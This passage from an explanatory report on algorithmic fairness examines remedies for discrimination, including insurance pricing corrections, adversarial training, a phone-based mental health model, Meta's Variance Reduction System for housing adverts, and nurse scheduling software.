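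Imana and colleagues tested the correction only in simulations. They assumed that the error rates were known exactly and that the platform responds to people's true race, even when BISG misclassifies them. If the platform relied heavily on location, the errors might exaggerate the skew instead, as they did with the insurance premiums. A stricter probability threshold reduces the errors but excludes people whose name and address don't clearly indicate one race.

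### When the records themselves are biased

Even auditors who know everyone's group can miss discrimination if the outcomes in their data are wrong. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets, including loan records, income data and chest X-rays, and damaged the training data in controlled ways:

- To make the disadvantaged group underrepresented, they removed 20%, 80% or all of its members.
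- To create label bias, they changed the same proportions of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones.
- To vary the strength of the proxies, they removed the inputs most closely related to the group one at a time.

They always tested the resulting models on undamaged data. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between groups in how often a model correctly predicted a favourable outcome. Proxy strength is the AUC for predicting the group from the other inputs.

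| Data | Proxy strength | Undamaged data | Group removed | 20% of outcomes changed | All outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

*For the X-rays, a "favourable" outcome is a correct diagnosis, because it leads to treatment.*

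Removing the whole group from the training data significantly widened the gap in two of the eight comparisons, and changing all its favourable outcomes did so in six. In six of the eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when the group was left out than when it was included with 20% of outcomes changed, though most of these differences were within the normal variation between runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce data on disadvantaged groups first for testing models.

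In the income data, the changed outcomes did less harm with each proxy the researchers removed. In the employment data, where the proxies were weak, the model couldn't separate the groups well, so its predictions got worse for both. Prejudice in the records can therefore harm both groups and leave only a small gap between them.

The researchers could measure this because they had kept undamaged data for testing. A company usually tests its model on records from the same source as its training data. If those records contain the same prejudice, a model that has learned it will seem accurate. Ceccon and colleagues recommend comparing several targets, as the researchers who studied the hospital system did.

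## What happened when remedies were tried

A company that has found an unfair gap can change its model, change how it delivers offers, or change the circumstances in which people have to respond. Deleting fields from Facebook's advertising tool barely changed its audiences, so most technical corrections use the protected characteristic instead.

### Correcting the insurer's prices

In the earlier insurance example, a driver's expected claims were a base amount, plus £200 if the car was powerful and £300 if the driver was a man. Leaving sex out of the model raised the amount it added for a powerful car from £200 to £350.

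The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a remedy in 2011. The insurer fits the model with sex included, which brings the weight on the car back to 2. When it sets prices, it ignores each customer's own sex and gives everyone the average value of g. Half of its customers are men, so the price is

2x + 3 × 0.5 = 2x + 1.5

or £150 for an ordinary car and £350 for a powerful one. A powerful car now adds £200, which is its real effect on claims.

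Mathias Lindholm and colleagues later developed this idea for insurance in a form that suits any kind of model. If μ(x, g) is the expected cost of a driver with car x and sex g, the two ways of pricing are

group-blind price = Σ μ(x, g) × P(g | x)

averaged price = Σ μ(x, g) × P(g)

where each sum covers men and women. Men drive 75% of the powerful cars, so the group-blind price of one is 0.75 × £500 + 0.25 × £200 = £425. The averaged price uses men's share of all customers instead, 0.5 × £500 + 0.5 × £200 = £350. A group-blind model in effect guesses each driver's sex from the car, and averaging removes the guess. If being a man added more to the cost of one kind of car than the other, the averaged prices might not cover total claims, and the insurer would have to rescale them.

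Residualising goes further, because the insurer subtracts from each signal its average for the driver's own group. Since 75% of men and 25% of women have a powerful car, a man with one gets a value of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and a woman with one gets 0.75. The weight on the adjusted signal is again 2, but the signal's average is now the same for men and women, so their average prices are the same too.

| Driver | Expected claims | Sex deleted | Averaged | Residualised |
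|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, ordinary car | £0 | £75 | £150 | £200 |
| Woman, powerful car | £200 | £425 | £350 | £400 |
| Man, ordinary car | £300 | £75 | £150 | £100 |
| Man, powerful car | £500 | £425 | £350 | £300 |
| *Men's average minus women's* | £400 | £175 | £100 | £0 |
| *Average error* | – | £112.50 | £150 | £200 |

Averaging makes the insurer's predictions less accurate, which critics often object to in such corrections. But the lost accuracy came from guessing people's sex, so anyone who thinks insurers shouldn't use sex has little reason to miss it. A rival that kept guessing could still charge women with ordinary cars £75 instead of £150 and take their business, so the correction is easier to sustain if every insurer has to make it.

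The table also shows that a correction can affect people in surprising ways. Averaging helps women with powerful cars, who were paying for other people's risk, but the three-quarters of women who have ordinary cars pay twice as much as before.

With averaging, the insurer needs to know customers' sex only while fitting the model, and a sample of customers might be enough. Residualising requires it to know the sex of everyone it quotes a price to. It also means charging a woman £100 more than a man for the same car, which the *Test-Achats* ruling prohibits in the European Union.

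### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training is an attempt to remove group information without using anyone's group at the moment of decision. Engineers train two models together. One predicts the target, and the other, the opponent, tries to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions. The first model learns to minimise

prediction error − λ × opponent's error

so it does well if its own predictions are accurate and the opponent's guesses are poor. The engineers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy they will give up to confuse the opponent.

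If the insurer's model uses only the car to set prices, any price difference between cars lets the opponent predict a driver's sex correctly 75% of the time. With a large enough λ, the model would charge everyone £250. With more signals, the model has other options, some of them odd.

Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley explained the problem in 2018 with the example of hair length. Suppose an employer's scores are 7 points lower on average for women than for men because the women have less work experience, and 80% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair. A model that must equalise the averages without knowing anyone's sex can add 10 points for long hair, since (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7. This closes the gap, but the 20% of women without long hair gain nothing, while the 10% of men with long hair gain 10 points.

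The employer could close the same gap by adding 7 points to every woman's score. Lipton and colleagues argue that this open approach generally loses less accuracy for the same reduction in inequality, and it doesn't penalise women for having short hair. But it also explicitly treats applicants differently by sex, which employers often can't lawfully do. Their objection is strong against any method that aims for equal results while hiding the group from the final model. It is weaker against averaging, which doesn't aim for equal results and so doesn't lead the model to add points for a signal because it is typical of women.

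### A mental health score for 55 people

Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, tested a method related to residualising on real data. They reanalysed phone records from a ten-week study of 34 men and 21 women to predict who scored in the upper or lower half of the group on a mental health questionnaire. The most accurate of their five models was right for 87.16% of the men and 71.31% of the women.

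One correction replaced each person's values with a rank within their own gender. Men and women use phones differently, so a number of calls that is normal for one sex may be unusual for the other. Applied to a college entrance test, the same method would count a woman at the 80th percentile among women the same as a man at the 80th percentile among men, whatever their actual scores.

The correction cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 15.85 percentage points to 1.66, with the model right for 78.49% of the men and 76.83% of the women. Women were 0.68 times as likely as men to get the healthier label before the correction and 1.09 times as likely after it. Whether a ratio near 1 is desirable depends on how healthy the men and women really are and on what the label leads to. For example, the healthier label is not an advantage in an app that offers help to people with the less healthy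 one.

In such a small group, these percentages mean that the model got about three more men wrong and one more woman right. Researchers call it levelling down when a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. This case was partly levelling down, since about three-fifths of the narrowing came from the men's losses and the rest from the women's gains. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases where rules meant to make a system fairer leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

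Park and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell by 1.38 points, which they consider acceptable. Weighting their figures for each sex by the number of men and women gives a loss of about three points. They report that the improvements are statistically significant, but their tests compare 100 reshuffled runs on the same 55 people, so they provide little evidence about whether the correction would work for anyone else. An app would also need to know each user's gender to apply the correction.

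### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The largest remedy tried so far changed how adverts are delivered. In June 2022, the American government sued Meta over discrimination in housing adverts, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also had to build a system to make the people who see a housing advert more closely resemble the people the advertiser had targeted.

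Meta called this the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here doesn't have its usual statistical meaning. For each sex or racial group, the system calculates an eligible share, which is the group's share of all the adverts that Meta showed to the target audience in the past 30 days. It compares this with the delivered share, the group's share of the views of the advert in question:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

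If women have an eligible share of 50% and a delivered share of 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Moving a tenth of all views from women to men would make the two shares match.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Meta's engineers reduced this number:

1. When a housing advert could appear on someone's screen, the system looks up which groups have had less than their eligible share of it.
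2. A model combines this with a numerical summary of the user's past activity, and predicts whether showing the advert to this user would help.
3. If so, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed amount, large enough to bring a housing advert to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. If not, it leaves the bid alone or lowers it.
4. The auction goes ahead as usual, and the system updates its totals after a batch of views.

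In the simplified auction described earlier, a job advert scored 1.9p for a woman and lost to a rival that scored 2p. Raising its bid by 10% would increase its score to 2.09p, so it would win.

The model that adjusts the bids doesn't receive anyone's sex or race. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG, but it feeds only batch totals into the system, with random noise added for privacy. The model itself still relies on redundant encoding, because in training it learns which kinds of activity go with an improvement in those totals. The objection about hair length applies too, because a man whose activity resembles most women's will tend to get the adjustment meant for women.

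Meta tested two versions on its live system for two weeks. The version that could raise and lower bids reduced the share of housing adverts with more than 10% variance by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% for sex and 30% for race.

The settlement set compliance targets for housing adverts with at least 1,000 views. In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that by the end of that year, variance by sex had to be within 10% for 91.7% of these adverts, and variance by estimated race within 10% for 81.0%. In the first reporting period, the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, calculated that 89.7% complied for sex and 77.2% for race, above the interim targets of 82.6% and 72.2%. Guidehouse also verified that Meta met its targets for May to August 2024. Guidehouse worked from figures that Meta supplied and ran no adverts of its own.

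### Fewer people at a higher price

For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, researchers ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and declared one in each pair to be about housing, which switched VRS on. They used adverts for other things, such as a hair product, golf and college degrees, because Meta doesn't allow undeclared housing adverts. Each advert ran for 24 hours with a $20 budget and a target list of equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

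In the 18 pairs that tested race, every advert without VRS had a variance above 10%, and every advert with VRS had a variance below 10%. For gender, there was less variance to correct, since 15 of the 18 adverts without VRS were already below 5%.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts run with VRS. Those adverts will look close to a baseline calculated from their own audiences, so the test is partly circular. But adverts for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women normally reach very different people, so the similarity of their audiences under VRS is good evidence that it works.

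With VRS, the adverts also reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advert, which is levelling down in the full sense. The advert should have gained White and male viewers, but mostly it lost Black and female viewers without replacing them.

The settlement doesn't prevent this, because its formula counts views, not people. An advert that reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times has a variance of zero. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that regulators should count the people reached and forbid levelling down. She also points out that VRS covers only race and gender, so it does nothing about disability or national origin, or about disadvantages specific to, say, Black women.

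Another weakness of the targets is that they count an advert with a million views the same as one with a thousand. The outside evaluation estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political adverts. If Meta left out the most-viewed 19%, as the target for race would allow, the correction would not cover nearly 79% of all views. There is no evidence that Meta chose adverts in this way.

The researchers then tried a much simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The higher cost of VRS therefore comes from Meta's design, and a platform could reduce unequal delivery without the extra cost.

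Splitting the budget requires someone to sort people by race and sex before showing them any ads. The researchers could do this with North Carolina's voter records, but most advertisers have no such data, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on protected characteristics. Meta could sort people itself, using the estimates it already makes for VRS. This would make its use of group data more open than it is now, though a court might find it harder to accept. Even with equal budgets, audiences may be unequal because some groups cost more to reach.

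Court oversight of VRS was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. Meta had also volunteered to use VRS for job and credit adverts, without binding targets, and the system's weaker effect there suggests that the legal obligation mattered. When the researchers declared the hair product advert as housing, 43–44% of its views went to Black users. The share was 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit advert, not far below the 60–65% it reached with no correction.

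### Changing when and how people can qualify

Better modelling would do little to correct for the health app's evening prompt, which people on evening shifts couldn't answer. Averaging over the groups would lower the estimated chance that someone who didn't answer is motivated by only one percentage point, from 23% to 22%, so the same people would get coaching and the selection-rate ratio would stay at 0.78.

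The app could use group membership openly and raise the share of group B it picks from 42% to 54%, to match group A's. Out of every 100 people in group B, it would have to pick 12 more from the 58 who were silent, without knowing who was at work. Only 31% of those silent people are motivated, so fewer than four of the 12 would be.

Asking people when they are free works much better, even if many don't reply. Suppose half of the evening workers tell the app their hours and get the prompt at a time that suits them. Then 57% of group A and 51% of group B qualify, and the ratio rises to 0.89. Both groups gain, and everyone who newly qualifies is motivated. However, the company needs 54 coaching places for every 100 users instead of 48. If it can't afford the extra places and holds a lottery, group A's rate falls to about 51%, so some of its members lose a place to people who used to be at work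 when the prompt arrived.

Availability can become a proxy variable. A user who is never free between Friday evening and Saturday evening has probably revealed her religion, and one who is free only during school hours has probably revealed that she has children. The company can limit the risk by using the answers to schedule prompts but not to calculate the score. It can also avoid asking about availability by leaving each prompt open for a day.

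A second way to qualify helps people who can't act at the rewarded time but can show the same quality at another. The language app could accept 70 minutes of practice a week, in any pattern, as an alternative to a seven-day streak. To check that the two are equivalent, it could compare the share of people qualifying by each route who are still learning three months later. If the figures are 70% for the streak and 69% for the alternative, the alternative is almost as accurate. If the second figure is only 50%, the streak was measuring something useful, and the company has to decide how much that matters.

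Foodinho could have treated its couriers similarly by giving the same credit for any hour when orders outnumbered couriers. A rainy Tuesday lunchtime would then count as much as Saturday dinner, and a courier who kept the sabbath could earn as much credit per shift as anyone else. Car insurers have less room to do this. If driving at 2 a.m. makes the same person more likely to crash, careful driving at noon isn't equivalent to careful driving at 2 a.m.

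### Sharing out the night shifts

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching hospital in Taiwan where managers in eight departments had drawn up the shifts of 156 nurses by hand. From July 2023, software proposed the schedules instead, using the nurses' stated preferences and estimates of how much work each could handle.

The schedules had to follow fixed rules, such as no day shift straight after a night shift. Within those rules, the software balanced several aims, including meeting preferences and spreading hours, weekends and nights evenly between individual nurses. It had no quota for any group. The hospital used groups only to check the results, which a committee reviewed every month.

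Novices, defined as nurses with less than three years' experience, made up 26.9% of the staff. The researchers compared this figure with the share of unpopular shifts that went to novices. A ratio of 1 means the two shares were equal.

| Type of shift | January–June 2023, by hand | July–December 2023, with software |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| Weekend | 1.43 | 1.04 |
| Overtime | 1.38 | 1.02 |
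| Consecutive nights | 1.35 | 1.01 |

This figure compares novices with the whole staff, so it isn't the selection-rate ratio used elsewhere. Novices had been about twice as likely as their more experienced colleagues to get a night shift.

Night shifts still had to be covered, so the other nurses' share of them rose from 58% to 73%. But these nurses also benefited, because the hospital met 88.1% of all preferences after the change, up from 72.4%, and the rate rose by more than 13 percentage points in every experience group. The software could search far more combinations than a person with a spreadsheet, who can easily overlook a swap that would suit two nurses better. The time managers spent on scheduling also fell from 32 hours a month to 6.

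Even so, the share of preferences met eventually fell from 84.6% to 79.3% when Shia and colleagues reran the schedules with more weight on equal workloads. Novices' ratios stayed between 0.98 and 1.09 under all seven settings they tried, so the hospital could have given more weight to preferences without bringing back the old pattern.

The study has no comparison group. It compares the first half of one year with the second half at one hospital, where nurses also received training and explanations of their shifts, and a new oversight committee was formed. Any of these could have contributed to the results, as could an unrelated change that summer.

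The published counts are also puzzling. Novices have exactly 69 shifts in each of the four categories before the change and 49 in each afterwards. The total for the first six months is 164 night shifts, but eight departments with even one nurse on duty each night would need more than 1,400. The counts must cover only some of the shifts, and it is unclear which. Until someone explains this, the improvement is more credible than the precise ratios.

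Experience isn't a protected characteristic, although novice nurses are probably younger on average. The study doesn't report results by age, sex, disability or religion, and an even spread of shifts can still disadvantage some people. For example, a nurse who keeps the sabbath on Saturdays can't work her schedule if she is assigned exactly her share of Saturday shifts, even though her ratio is 1. Her stated preferences might protect her, but the software weighs preferences against other aims, and 11 of the 24 nurses interviewed described tension when it overrode theirs. The hospital could make requests based on a religious duty or a disability fixed rules, like the rule against working a day shift straight after a night shift.
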